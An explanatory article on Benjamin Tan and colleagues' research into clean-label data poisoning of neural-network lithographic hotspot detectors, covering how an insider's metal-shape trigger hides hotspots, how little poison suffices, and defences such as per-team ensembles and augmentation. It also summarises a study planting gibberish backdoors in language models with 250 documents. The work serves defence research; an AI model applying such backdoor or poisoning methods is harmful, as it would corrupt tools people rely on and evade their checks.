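# Benjamin Tan's research on data poisoning and backdoors in machine-learning tools for chip design

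## How could an insider corrupt a chip-design tool through its training data?

A dishonest employee can tamper with the training data of a machine-learning tool that checks computer-chip layouts so that it approves flawed ones. Liu, Tan and colleagues tested such an attack in *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD* (2020). They added doctored but correctly labelled examples, equal to about 4 per cent of the clean training data, and the neural network trained on them passed 97 per cent of the flawed layouts that contained a secret metal shape.

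Kang Liu and Benjamin Tan contributed equally to that paper, which they wrote with Ramesh Karri and Siddharth Garg at New York University (NYU). Tan had joined the university's Center for Cybersecurity in January 2019, after a doctorate at the University of Auckland, and worked there until 2021, first as a postdoctoral associate and then as a research assistant professor. According to the University of Calgary's profile page, *Peng Seng Benjamin Tan*, he is now a tenured associate professor of electrical and software engineering there. The work belongs to a series on the weaknesses of machine learning in chip-design tools, the software with which engineers design and check chips. (Engineers call this software CAD, for computer-aided design, or EDA, for electronic design automation.) The main steps, with most of the dates from Tan's own list of publications, were these:

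- June 2019: a preprint on adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that fool a model whose training nobody tampered with.
- September 2019: a first presentation of the poisoning attack, at a workshop on machine learning for chip design.
- February 2020: Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NNoculation*, proposed a general method for repairing sabotaged neural networks.
- March 2020: the conference paper on poisoning described above.
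- April 2020: Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Busters*, proposed a defence designed for chip layouts.
- September 2020: Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD*, gave the full account of the attack, with another defence. The journal printed it in June 2021.
- 2021: two further papers, one on fooling the same kind of tool with perturbed inputs and one on robust machine learning for chip testing.

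### Layouts that obey the rules and still print badly

A chip's layout is a drawing of the shapes, such as metal wires, that a factory must reproduce on silicon. In optical lithography, the factory shines light through a patterned plate, the photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Light spreads as it passes through narrow openings, so the images of neighbouring shapes distort one another. Early generations of chips needed little or no correction for this because their features were large compared with the wavelength of the light. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the distortion became severe from about the 22-nanometre (nm) generation onwards. Conventional lithography uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In the freely available 45 nm design kit that the NYU group used, two metal shapes can be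 65 nm apart, about a third of that wavelength.

Before a layout goes to the factory, an automatic design rule check (DRC) tests whether its shapes keep the required sizes and spacings. A layout can pass this check and still print badly, because how a wire prints depends on what surrounds it and on small variations in the manufacturing process, and no list of minimum distances covers every combination. A lithographic hotspot is a layout pattern that obeys the design rules but is likely to print with a defect, usually a broken wire (an open circuit) or two wires that run together (a short circuit). Designers can correct known hotspots, for instance by distorting the shapes on the photomask so that the printed result is right.

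Hotspots are difficult to find. A designer can cut the layout into small squares, called layout clips, and simulate how each one prints, but this is slow, though accurate. Pattern matching, which compares each clip with a library of known hotspots, is fast but has a high error rate on patterns that are not in the library. *Layout Hotspot Detection With Feature Tensor Generation and Deep Biased Learning* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2018) proposed a neural network to avoid both problems. After training on clips already labelled by simulation, the network could classify unfamiliar patterns without simulating each one. The NYU group based its own hotspot detectors, networks that label each clip "hotspot" or "non-hotspot", on this design.

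The same three kinds of method are still in use. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Layout Modeling Advances Hotspot Detection*, describe simulation, pattern matching and machine learning in much the same terms, and they identify the shortage of well-labelled training data as the main obstacle to machine learning. Simulation has become much faster. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the research institute IMEC, call computational lithography by far the largest computing workload in chip manufacturing. They used graphics processors to correct photomasks as much as 57 times faster than production software on ordinary processors. That weakens the original reason for replacing simulation, though perhaps not by much, because demand for computation is also growing with each generation of chips, and their system uses AI models in place of some of the most compute-intensive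 calculations.

A hotspot detector's two kinds of error are not equally serious. Yang and colleagues point out that a false alarm only adds some simulation time, because engineers simulate flagged clips anyway, while a missed hotspot could make the chip fail. Engineers don't simulate the clips that the detector passes. A saboteur therefore only needs to make the detector label a hotspot "non-hotspot", which is the error that the procedure is least likely to catch.

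### One clip through the detector

The clips in the NYU experiments came from an open-source circuit design laid out in the 45-nanometre kit. Each clip measures 1110 by 1110 nm, but only the central 195 by 195 nm, about 3 per cent of the area, is examined. The rest is included because the surroundings affect how the centre prints.

The group determined each clip's true label by running it through Calibre, a commercial lithography simulator that draws error markers where the printed shapes would go wrong. A clip counts as a hotspot if at least one marker has 30 per cent or more of its area inside the clip's central region. Liu and colleagues explain in the journal article that a well-known benchmark from a 2012 competition was unsuitable because it comes without the simulation settings, which the group needed to work out a clip's true label after altering it.

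The clip then becomes a black-and-white image with one pixel per nanometre, in which metal has the value 1 and empty space the value 0. That makes 1,232,100 pixels, a heavy load for a neural network, so the group compressed the image by the method of Yang and colleagues. They cut it into a grid of 10 by 10 blocks, each 111 pixels on a side, and applied the discrete cosine transform to every block. The transform rewrites a block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and gives the strength of each pattern as a number called a coefficient. If I(x, y) is the value of the pixel at position (x, y), the coefficient for frequencies m and n is

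D(m, n) = Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)m / 111] · cos[π(y + ½)n / 111]

When m and n are both zero, the cosines equal 1 and the coefficient is the number of metal pixels in the block. Larger values of m and n correspond to finer detail. Most of the fine-detail coefficients in layouts are close to zero, so dropping them loses little information. The group kept the 32 lowest-frequency coefficients out of 12,321 in each block, which reduced the clip to a 10 x 10 x 32 array of 3,200 numbers, about 1/385 of the original count. The blocks keep their places in the grid, which preserves information about which parts of the layout are next to each other.

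This array goes into a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over a grid and combines each cell with its neighbours. The basic version has four convolutional layers and two pooling steps that shrink the grid from 10 by 10 to 5 by 5 and then to 2 by 2. A layer of 250 units then feeds two outputs, the probabilities of "hotspot" and "non-hotspot", and the higher one decides the label. For the journal article, the group also built a deeper network with eight convolutional layers and 36 coefficients per block.

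During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the true labels. This process uses no definition of a hotspot, so any feature of the clips that reliably appears with one label can become evidence for that label, even if the feature has nothing to do with optics.

### Poisoned data with truthful labels

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs normally, so an accuracy test on clean examples does not expose the backdoor.

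*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made the idea familiar with an example about road signs. The researchers added a small yellow square to pictures of stop signs, labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs, and trained a sign-recognition network on them together with the genuine pictures. Average accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point, but the network classified about 90 per cent of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. Garg later worked on the hotspot papers.

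That attack would be hard to repeat at a chip-design firm for two reasons. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the network on the victim's behalf, as a cloud provider might, and can change the training procedure at will. Their poisoned examples also had false labels. Anyone who looked at the training set could have noticed a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign, and labels on layout clips can be checked even more mechanically, by rerunning the simulation and comparing the results.

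The hotspot attack passes that check because it is clean-label poisoning, in which every tampered example keeps its true label. The attacker takes clips that really are non-hotspots and adds the trigger, an extra metal shape in a particular position. Simulation confirms that the clips are still non-hotspots. But across the training set, the shape in that position appears with the label "non-hotspot" far more regularly than it would in untampered layouts. The network learns this association alongside the genuine signs of a good or bad layout. When the attacker later puts the same shape into a clip that is a hotspot, the detector classifies it as a non-hotspot.

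### The dishonest designer

Liu and colleagues took the idea of a saboteur inside the design process from *CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019), which Karri co-wrote, but the two scenarios are only loosely similar. *CAD-Base* is mainly about the companies that make chip-design tools, which might plant flaws in customers' chips to hurt a competitor or because a government forced them to. In one variant, a rogue employee at the design house switches on a backdoor that the toolmaker has already hidden in the software. In the hotspot papers, the toolmaker is not involved, the people who train the detector are honest, and the corruption comes entirely from the training data.

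The attacker is a physical designer, someone who draws chip layouts. The attacker knows that the design house is about to replace slow simulation with a neural network and is collecting layout clips from several designers into a common training set. The need for large amounts of data, which Zhu and colleagues describe, gives a firm good reason to pool clips. Liu and colleagues observe that the creator or host of a public dataset would be in a similar position to do harm.

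The attacker otherwise has no control over the network's design or training, and can't mislabel clips because the labels come from simulation. The trigger must satisfy the design rules, which here require it to stay at least 65 nm away from existing metal. It must not touch any existing shape, since that could change what the circuit does. It also must not turn a good training clip into a hotspot, because the clip would then get a label that doesn't serve the attacker's purpose. To look innocent, it should be a shape that already occurs elsewhere in the layouts. Someone adding a yellow square to a digital photograph faces no comparable restrictions. These restrictions make the attack harder, but they also leave a colleague with few grounds for objecting to a poisoned clip.

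The attacker aims to keep the detector from finding hotspots that arise in the design, not to add new flaws. The attacker or a collaborator must still have access to layouts once the detector is in service, because the trigger has to be inserted into each clip that the detector is meant to miss. The scheme also depends on the firm trusting the detector's "non-hotspot" classifications. A firm that simulated every clip anyway would find the defects, although it would then gain little from having a detector. Liu and colleagues do not cite a known case of such sabotage, and the scenario is best read as a test of what an attacker could do by tampering with data alone.

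Liu and colleagues note in *Bias Busters* that if someone finds the hidden hotspots before fabrication, the firm has wasted design effort. If nobody does, yield falls, meaning a smaller share of the manufactured chips work. This sabotage is cruder than some attacks in *CAD-Base*, which could leak an encryption key or make a processor misbehave on command. It may also be easier to deny, since hotspots also occur in designs nobody has sabotaged, and detectors trained on clean data miss some of them.

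## How well did the hidden trigger work?

Every label in the poisoned training set was correct, but the set as a whole was misleading about how layouts print. For the March 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues started with 72,363 non-hotspot clips and 104,855 hotspot clips. They then added 7,586 non-hotspots that contained the trigger, equal to about 4.3 per cent of the clean total. The group added the trigger only to non-hotspots, which made up 43 per cent of the combined set. A hotspot that contains the trigger can still print badly, but the training data included no hotspots with the trigger added from which the network could have learned this.

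### A shortcut in the training data

A much simplified detector shows what training does with such data. Suppose that the detector sums up the genuine evidence in a clip as a number e, which is positive if the layout looks sound and negative if it looks faulty. It then adds a weight w if the trigger is present. With t equal to 1 for clips that contain the trigger and 0 for all others, the probability of "non-hotspot" is

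p = 1 / (1 + exp(−e − w·t))

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss, which is −log p for a true non-hotspot and −log(1 − p) for a true hotspot. A larger w reduces the loss on the 7,586 doctored clips and doesn't change it on any other clip, because t is zero there, so no example lowers w. If w reaches 6, a hotspot with e = −3 gets a "non-hotspot" probability of 5 per cent without the trigger and 95 per cent with it.

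Liu and colleagues explain the real network's behaviour in much the same way, although it has no single weight for the trigger. They say the trigger becomes a "shortcut" to the answer "non-hotspot" and outweighs a layout's genuine features when the two conflict.

Correctly labelled poison does not always have this effect. In the simplified detector, each doctored clip raises w in proportion to 1 − p, so w hardly grows if the genuine evidence has already brought p close to 1. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports the same problem with photographs. Even at 25 per cent poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one class of image, because the network could recognise the poisoned pictures by their ordinary contents. Making those pictures harder to classify made the attack effective. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label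 Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, still describe clean-label attacks as generally harder to carry out than attacks with false labels, though less likely to be noticed.

The simple method may have worked here, although it failed on photographs, because layout clips are already hard to classify. The group's clean detector misclassified 18 per cent of ordinary non-hotspots, which left many errors that a shortcut could remove. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

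### The March 2020 result

The clean detector correctly classified 82 per cent of non-hotspots and 95 per cent of hotspots. This imbalance was partly deliberate, as the group chose the most accurate version of the network among those that caught more than 95 per cent of hotspots, and accepted many false alarms as a result.

The poisoned detector had the same design as the clean one and was about as accurate on ordinary clips. But it labelled 97 per cent of the 13,888 test hotspots that carried the trigger as non-hotspots. It also labelled every test non-hotspot with the trigger correctly, although the clean detector raised a false alarm on almost one ordinary non-hotspot in five. The trigger apparently suppressed both correct and false alarms, as one would expect if the detector had learned to use it as a shortcut for identifying non-hotspots. The trigger's metal shape alone does not explain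 the result, since detectors that the group later trained on untampered data still caught most of the hotspots that contained it.

The 97 per cent refers only to hotspots that could carry the trigger within the attacker's restrictions on spacing and labels. The group tried to insert the shape at one predetermined position in each clip, and the test set had only about a tenth as many doctored hotspots as ordinary ones, of which there were 145,489. If the restrictions account for that difference, this trigger could have hidden about 9 per cent of the hotspots in the test set. A designer who controls the surrounding layout might be able to hide more, but the experiments did not test this.

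Later work by Tan, Kang Liu and others suggests that hotspot detectors rely on irrelevant features even when nobody has tampered with their data. In *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied five methods that highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. Under four of them, a detector of the type designed by Yang and colleagues tended to focus on corners and boundaries in the layout where there was no defect. Sun and colleagues then built a network that maps where the defect lies before giving a label. It caught 99.78 per cent of hotspots and raised false alarms on 5.29 per cent of non-hotspots.

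They did not test that network on poisoned data, and it might not be immune. It is trained to output an empty defect map for a non-hotspot, so a trigger that appears only on non-hotspots would predict an empty map as reliably as it predicts the non-hotspot label.

### Other networks and a second trigger

The March 2020 paper reported one poisoned network and one trigger. Liu and colleagues repeated the attack in their September 2020 journal article, with a second metal shape as the trigger and several other networks. The original network has nine layers, and the deeper one has 13. Without poisoning, the deeper network was six percentage points more accurate on non-hotspots and equally accurate on hotspots.

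| Network | Trigger in the training data | Share of hotspots with a trigger that the network passed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 layers | First shape | 97% |
| 9 layers | Second shape | 96% |
| 13 layers | First shape | 100% |
| 13 layers | Second shape | 100% |
| 13 layers | Both shapes, on separate clips | Up to 99% |
| Residual, sparse and binarized networks | First shape | Close to 100% |

Neither trigger shape reduced accuracy on clean clips. The poisoned nine-layer networks were two percentage points better than the clean one on ordinary non-hotspots. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the poisoned clips raised the proportion of non-hotspots in the training data. A firm comparing detectors on clean test clips could therefore have preferred a poisoned one. The attacker could use either trigger on the network trained on both shapes, but that network also received about twice as much poisoned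 data, equal to nearly 9 per cent of the clean data.

The group saw a hint that networks with more capacity to learn are also more susceptible, since the trigger worked slightly more often on the 13-layer network. The evidence is weak, because the gap is only three or four percentage points and the sparse networks, in which the group fixed an eighth, a quarter or half of the weights at zero, were about as vulnerable as the others. The 13-layer result also counts slightly against the idea that the attack works because non-hotspots are hard to classify, since that network classified them more accurately.

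The binarized network, whose weights and internal values can each take only two values, was less accurate than the others on clean clips but just as vulnerable to the attack. It received small black-and-white images of the layouts instead of the compressed arrays of frequency coefficients, so the attack doesn't depend on that form of compression.

All of these networks were trained on clips from a single open-source design in a 45 nm academic kit, and no firm had used any of them on commercial chips. This limitation has been hard to remove. Sun and colleagues, who also needed to simulate their clips, used data based on the same kit. The NYU experiments also used more hotspots than non-hotspots, although Sun and colleagues note that hotspots are usually the rarer class. In their own test set, hotspots made up about 5 per cent of the clips. The attack may well work on such data too, but the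 NYU results don't establish how much poisoned data it would need.

### How little poison was enough

An attacker wants to poison as few clips as possible, because each one increases the risk of discovery. Liu and colleagues tested ratios of poisoned to clean clips from 0.05 to 4 per cent on the 13-layer network. At 0.05 per cent, or about 90 poisoned clips, the network still classified most clips with a trigger correctly. The second trigger shape began to bias the network towards labelling hotspots "non-hotspot" at 0.1 per cent (about 180 clips), and the first did so at 0.3 per cent (about 530). At 3 per cent, or about 5,300 clips, both shapes gave the attacker nearly complete control.

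These thresholds are rough because Liu and colleagues trained the network only once at each ratio. Training is partly random, so a repeat could give somewhat different numbers. They say that the results indicate a trend and that averages over several runs would be more representative. The difference between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the second shape makes a better trigger. The near-total success at 3 per cent is better supported, since it occurred with both shapes and agrees with the results at about 4 per cent on other networks.

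Other clean-label attacks can work at lower ratios. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a successful attack on image classifiers using specially crafted pictures equal to 0.05 per cent of the training set, a ratio at which the metal shapes had almost no effect.

A ratio also may not be the right measure. The group used one size of clean dataset, so its experiments can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned clips from the effect of their number. With language models, the number seems to matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models learned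 from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

If hotspot detectors behave in the same way, 5,300 doctored clips would also be enough in a much larger collection, so pooling more data would give a firm little protection. The comparison is loose, because Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter documents at will, whereas the hotspot attacker has to keep the true labels and obey the design rules. A test with hotspot data would need several training sets of different sizes, each with the same number of doctored clips.

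### Why checking the data did not expose the attack

The doctored clips pass a design rule check, and a repeat simulation confirms their labels. Liu and colleagues also looked for a visible difference between clean and doctored clips. They used t-SNE, a method that plots complicated data in two dimensions so that similar items lie close together. They applied it to the arrays of 3,200 numbers that enter the nine-layer network, and the clean and doctored clips were mixed together with no clear boundary. The trigger is one small shape among many, and other differences between layouts obscure it.

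The plot rules out an easy visual check but not every check of the data. Thousands of doctored clips contained the same shape in the same position, always with the same label. A firm might find this pattern by counting how often shapes recur at each position and checking whether they appear mostly with one label, at least when the trigger is fixed, as in these experiments. The group left triggers of varying size and location for future work, so it is not known whether an attacker could avoid such a check and still succeed.

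The difference was much clearer inside the poisoned network. The group applied t-SNE to the activations (a layer's numerical outputs) just before the network's final decision. In the clean network, clips with the trigger overlapped with ordinary clips of the same class, whether hotspot or non-hotspot. In the poisoned network, clips with the trigger formed separate clusters with almost no overlap, which lay closer to the ordinary non-hotspots than to the ordinary hotspots. This agrees with the shortcut explanation, since the network had learned to represent the trigger as distinct and associated with good layouts.

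Liu and colleagues left open whether the separation could help to detect an attack. They knew which clips contained the trigger when they compared the groups. A defender would have to recognise a suspicious cluster without that knowledge, and a network without a backdoor may also form clusters, for example around different styles of layout. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, argues that defences against clean-label attacks need to examine a network's internal representations or its behaviour during training. But in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), a test that searches internal representations for outliers could not pick out correctly labelled poisoned images on any of four datasets.

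## Which defences stopped it, and at what cost?

A firm that cannot identify the doctored clips can still try to repair the network after training, or train it in a way that makes the clips harmless. By 2020 researchers had several repair methods for image classifiers, but Liu and colleagues concluded that these did not suit chip layouts. They proposed two defences during training. Training a separate detector on each design team's data and taking a majority vote cut the attack success rate from about 100 per cent to between 7 and 15 per cent. In a different experiment, adding altered copies of the training clips cut it from more than 80 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent, but required a lot of simulation.

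### Defences built for photographs

Neural Cleanse is a 2019 method for reconstructing the trigger from the sabotaged network. It searches for a small change that pushes the network's output towards one label, whatever the picture shows. The defender can then retrain the network on correctly labelled examples that contain the reconstructed trigger. In *Bias Busters*, Liu and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on a hotspot detector. The method works on pixels but the detector takes frequency coefficients, so they first had to add a layer to the network that converts pixels to coefficients. The reconstructed shape looked little like the real trigger.

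Liu and colleagues blame the poor reconstruction on the search's freedom to change any pixel. A real trigger can only add metal, must keep its distance from existing shapes and has to form a regular block. A search within those limits might do better, but the group left that to future work. The special nature of layouts probably doesn't fully explain the problem. The 2021 version of *NNoculation*, a paper Tan co-wrote on a repair method, reports that Neural Cleanse identified the attacker's chosen label for only two of eight backdoored image classifiers. A poor reconstruction can still be useful, since retraining with a fragment of the trigger weakened some of those backdoors. Liu and colleagues show the shape they recovered from the hotspot detector but do not report whether retraining with it would have helped.

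Fine-pruning, which Kang Liu and Garg had published with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt in 2018, removes the neurons that stay inactive when the network processes clean data, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. It then briefly retrains the network on the clean data. The defender therefore needs examples that are certain to be clean, but in the hotspot scenario every clip comes from the firm's own designers, and nobody knows which of them is dishonest. The firm could pay a trusted outsider for clean clips, though the shortage of data that led it to pool clips would probably make this expensive. Data was still scarce in 2026, when *RTLGuard*, a defence for language models that write chip-design code, raised the same objection to repair methods that need large amounts of clean data.

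*NNoculation* also needs some clean data, and it works in two stages. The defender first replaces 10 to 60 per cent of the pixels in clean pictures with random noise, then retrains the network on the noisy and clean versions with larger weight adjustments than usual. This weakens the backdoor without the defender having to guess what the trigger is. The defender then runs the original and retrained networks side by side and sets aside the pictures on which they disagree, since many of these probably contain the trigger. Once there are 200, the defender uses them to train another network to add the trigger to clean pictures, and retrains on the results with correct labels.

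The attacks originally succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on the eight image classifiers, which covered handwritten digits, everyday objects, road signs and faces. After both stages of the defence, they succeeded between 0 and 3 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The method also stopped a clean-label attack on handwritten digits.

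Liu and colleagues did not run *NNoculation* on a hotspot detector. They argue that random pixel noise would add specks of metal to the layout, breaking the design rules, and might also change a clip's true label. The label problem seems more serious, because a false label would teach the network something untrue about how layouts print. Broken design rules may not matter in training images, since nobody has to manufacture them.

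The second stage has another weakness for this purpose, because it needs many examples from the attacker. In the main tests, 20 per cent of incoming pictures carried the trigger. In a test that varied this share on one face-recognition network, the attack success rate fell almost to zero once the share exceeded 4 per cent. A saboteur who hid a few dozen hotspots among the millions of clips in a full layout would stay far below that share, and ordinary disagreements between the two networks would outnumber the suspicious ones.

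### One detector per design team

The ensemble defence, which Liu and colleagues proposed in *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD*, keeps the doctored clips away from most of the detectors. The group simulated a firm with three design teams, one of which had a dishonest member. They trained a separate detector on each team's clips, and the final label was the one that at least two detectors gave. The doctored clips equalled more than 3 per cent of the clean data, enough to give the attacker almost complete control of a single detector trained on all the clips.

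With the nine-layer network and the first trigger shape, the compromised detector alone passed 4,303 of 4,347 hotspots that contained the trigger, or 99 per cent. The majority vote passed 13 per cent with the nine-layer network and 7 per cent with the 13-layer network. With the second trigger shape, it passed 15 per cent with nine layers and 10 per cent with 13. When the insider planted both shapes, the 13-layer ensemble passed 9 per cent of hotspots with the first and 12 per cent with the second. Accuracy on ordinary clips did not fall. The nine-layer ensemble correctly classified 86 per cent of non-hotspots and 95 per cent of hotspots.

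The success rate does not reach zero because the attacker needs only two votes and already has one. If the compromised detector always answers "non-hotspot" when the trigger is present, a single miss by either clean detector decides the result. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each clean detector misses 5 per cent of hotspots and that their misses are independent. The chance that at least one of them misses a given hotspot is

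1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

or 9.75 per cent. If all three detectors were clean, two would have to miss the same hotspot, and the chance would be only 0.7 per cent.

Some of the measured rates are higher than 9.75 per cent, so the clean detectors must have missed more than 5 per cent of the hotspots in those tests. A hotspot passes the vote only if at least one clean detector misses it, so a success rate of 15 per cent means that one of the two missed at least 7.5 per cent of the hotspots with that trigger. This may have happened because each detector had only about a third of the data, or because the added shape makes a clip slightly unfamiliar. In *Bias Busters*, a clean nine-layer detector was also a little less accurate on hotspots with the trigger than on ordinary ones.

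More teams would help, up to a point. With five detectors, one of them compromised, a hotspot would go undetected only if at least two of the four clean ones missed it, which happens 1.4 per cent of the time under the same assumptions. But each detector would have less training data and would probably miss more. Liu and colleagues note that a firm may have hundreds of designers, and they leave the best number of groups as an open question.

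The defence adds almost no training time. One pass through a third of the data took about 15 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for the whole set. After training, each clip needs three classifications instead of one, but this still takes little computation compared with simulation.

The firm needs a record of who supplied which clips. If it had none and split the data at random, each part would contain roughly the original proportion of doctored clips, and all three detectors would probably learn the backdoor. Liu and colleagues were not certain that design firms keep such records. They also tested the defence against only one insider. Two insiders in different teams who agreed on a trigger could corrupt two of the three detectors and so control the majority vote.

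### Turning doctored clips into real hotspots

*Bias Busters*, which the NYU group wrote with Gaurav Rajavendra Reddy and Yiorgos Makris of the University of Texas at Dallas, tackles the shortcut directly. The trigger is a dependable sign of a non-hotspot only as long as no hotspot in the training data contains it. Defensive data augmentation adds hotspots that do contain it, and the defender doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like or who planted it. Reddy and Makris had earlier used variants of known hotspots to make detectors more accurate. The new method makes variants of every training clip:

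1. Select all the metal shapes that cross the clip's central region, and some others at random.
2. Pick a fixed number of their edges at random and shift each one sideways by a random distance, on the scale of nanometres.
3. Discard any variant that breaks the design rules.
4. Simulate the remaining variants to find their true labels.
5. Keep all the variants of original hotspots. Of the variants of original non-hotspots, keep only those that have become hotspots.
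6. Train the detector on the original clips and the variants together.

The method works because a shift of a few nanometres can decide whether a wire prints properly. When developers add altered pictures to an ordinary image dataset, they normally keep the original labels, since a blurred picture of a cat still shows a cat. Here the simulator labels each variant separately, and about 0.4 per cent of the variants made from non-hotspots are hotspots. When one of these hotspots comes from a doctored clip, it is a real hotspot that contains the attacker's trigger.

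The training set contained 2,194 doctored non-hotspots. With 500 variants of each, the method produced 1,285 hotspots from them, or one for about every 850 attempts. The edits can also move the trigger's own edges, but if the trigger remains recognisable, the share of triggered clips with the label "non-hotspot" falls from 100 per cent to

2,194 / (2,194 + 1,285) ≈ 63 per cent

This depends on discarding the variants that remain non-hotspots, because they greatly outnumber the new hotspots and keeping them would restore most of the association the defence is meant to break.

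It may seem odd that 63 per cent is low enough, since the trigger still appears more often with good layouts than with bad ones. The simplified detector from the previous section helps to explain it. There, no training example lowered the trigger's weight w. Now every hotspot that contains the trigger does. Suppose that the genuine evidence e is 3 in each triggered non-hotspot and −3 in each triggered hotspot. Training stops changing w when the upward and downward adjustments balance:

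2,194 / (1 + exp(3 + w)) = 1,285 / (1 + exp(3 − w))

The solution is a w of about 0.3, which gives a hotspot with the trigger a "non-hotspot" probability of about 6 per cent, down from 95 per cent when w was 6. The trigger still makes a "non-hotspot" result slightly more likely, but it no longer outweighs the layout's real features.

The real networks behaved similarly. Liu and colleagues trained them with different numbers of variants per clip and measured how often the trigger still hid a hotspot. The figures for three variants are calculated from the relative reductions they report.

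| Variants per training clip | Attack success, 9 layers | Attack success, 13 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 84% |
| 3 | About 68% | About 38% |
| 50 | 8% | 4% |
| 500 | 3% | 1% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 50 variants. The 13-layer network was slightly easier to sabotage but also easier to repair, and 25 variants per clip were enough to cut its figure to 5 per cent.

Augmentation also reduced false alarms. With 500 variants, the nine-layer network's accuracy on ordinary non-hotspots was 6 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on the clean data alone, and the 13-layer network gained 11 points. A firm might therefore want the extra data even if it trusted all its designers.

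### The price in simulation

Making and simulating one variant took 0.894 seconds on a single processor thread. With 22,194 training clips and 500 variants of each, the total is at most

22,194 × 500 × 0.894 seconds ≈ 9.9 million seconds

or about 115 days. This is an upper limit because variants that break the design rules never reach the simulator. In the October 2021 journal version, Liu and colleagues give a much lower estimate of 446,790 seconds, a little over five days, for about 500,000 clips. That is roughly the number of variants that they kept for training. But a firm can't know which variants to discard until it has simulated them, so the real cost probably lies somewhere between five and 115 days. With 50 variants per clip, the upper limit falls to about 11.5 days.

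The firm does this work once, before training, and can divide it among many processors. A hundred threads would finish even the 115-day job in little more than a day. The work is also small compared with the simulation that a detector replaces, since the central regions of 11.1 million clips, laid edge to edge, would cover only about 0.42 square millimetres. A firm that would otherwise simulate whole chips clip by clip should quickly recover the computing time, though it would presumably have to repeat the work for each new manufacturing process.

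The method may be harder to apply to advanced processes that use deep ultraviolet light, such as 193 nm, because they can require shapes to run in one direction and sit on a fixed grid. These rules limit the number of legal variants. Liu and colleagues expect fewer difficulties with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength and allows looser design rules. They cite experiments with a 7 nm design kit in which small shifts kept the layouts legal, but those experiments aimed to improve accuracy and did not involve poisoned data.

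### How reliable the figures are

The journal version of *Bias Busters* repeats the clip counts and success rates of the April 2020 preprint. Only 106 test hotspots contained the trigger, so a success rate of 3 per cent means three clips and 1 per cent means one. If those 106 clips were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for three successes would run from about 0.6 to 8 per cent. Chance can't explain a fall from more than 80 per cent to 3 per cent, but it could explain much of the difference between 50 variants and 500. The group also trained each network only once at each level of augmentation. On this evidence, a firm would have little reason to generate 500 variants rather than 50.

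The training data also differed from those in the attack papers. Only 950 of the 20,000 clean clips were hotspots, and the doctored clips equalled 11 per cent of the clean total instead of about 4 per cent. A firm's data would probably also contain few hotspots, so the results from the undefended networks are some evidence that the attack works under more realistic conditions, at least with this much poison. These differences make it hard to rank the two defences. Augmentation left a lower attack success rate, but the group tested the ensemble on 4,347 triggered hotspots, about 40 times as many as it used to test augmentation. The group did not try both defences on the same data or combine them.

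The group also did not test an insider who knew about augmentation. Such an insider could put the trigger only in clips with generous spacing, where small shifts would rarely create a hotspot, leaving the defender few triggered hotspots to train on. Instead, the group added the trigger to as many clips as the restrictions allowed. The image tests in *NNoculation* did include attackers who had trained their networks on noisy pictures to withstand the repair, and the attack's final success rate still stayed below 4 per cent.

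No other group appears to have tested either defence on hotspot detectors since. Pan, Chang and colleagues (*Robustify ML-based lithography hotspot detectors*, 2022) used design rules to guide how they changed the training objective, but they did so to protect detectors from adversarial perturbations. Success against such perturbations is not evidence that the method would remove a backdoor learned from doctored clips.

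## How far does the problem reach beyond this one detector?

Clean training data alone would not make a hotspot detector trustworthy. Before the NYU group presented its poisoning attack, *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a vendor could fool such a detector by altering only the layout under inspection. Other researchers have since planted backdoors in language models that write circuit code, which someone outside the firm could also do.

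### A vendor who alters only the layout

The attacker in the 2019 study is a vendor who sells finished blocks of layout. A chip designer runs a hotspot detector over a block before buying it, and the vendor wants a poor block to pass, either to save on design work or to waste the buyer's time. The journal version, *Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), has the fullest results. Its authors include researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who had helped to design the original detector.

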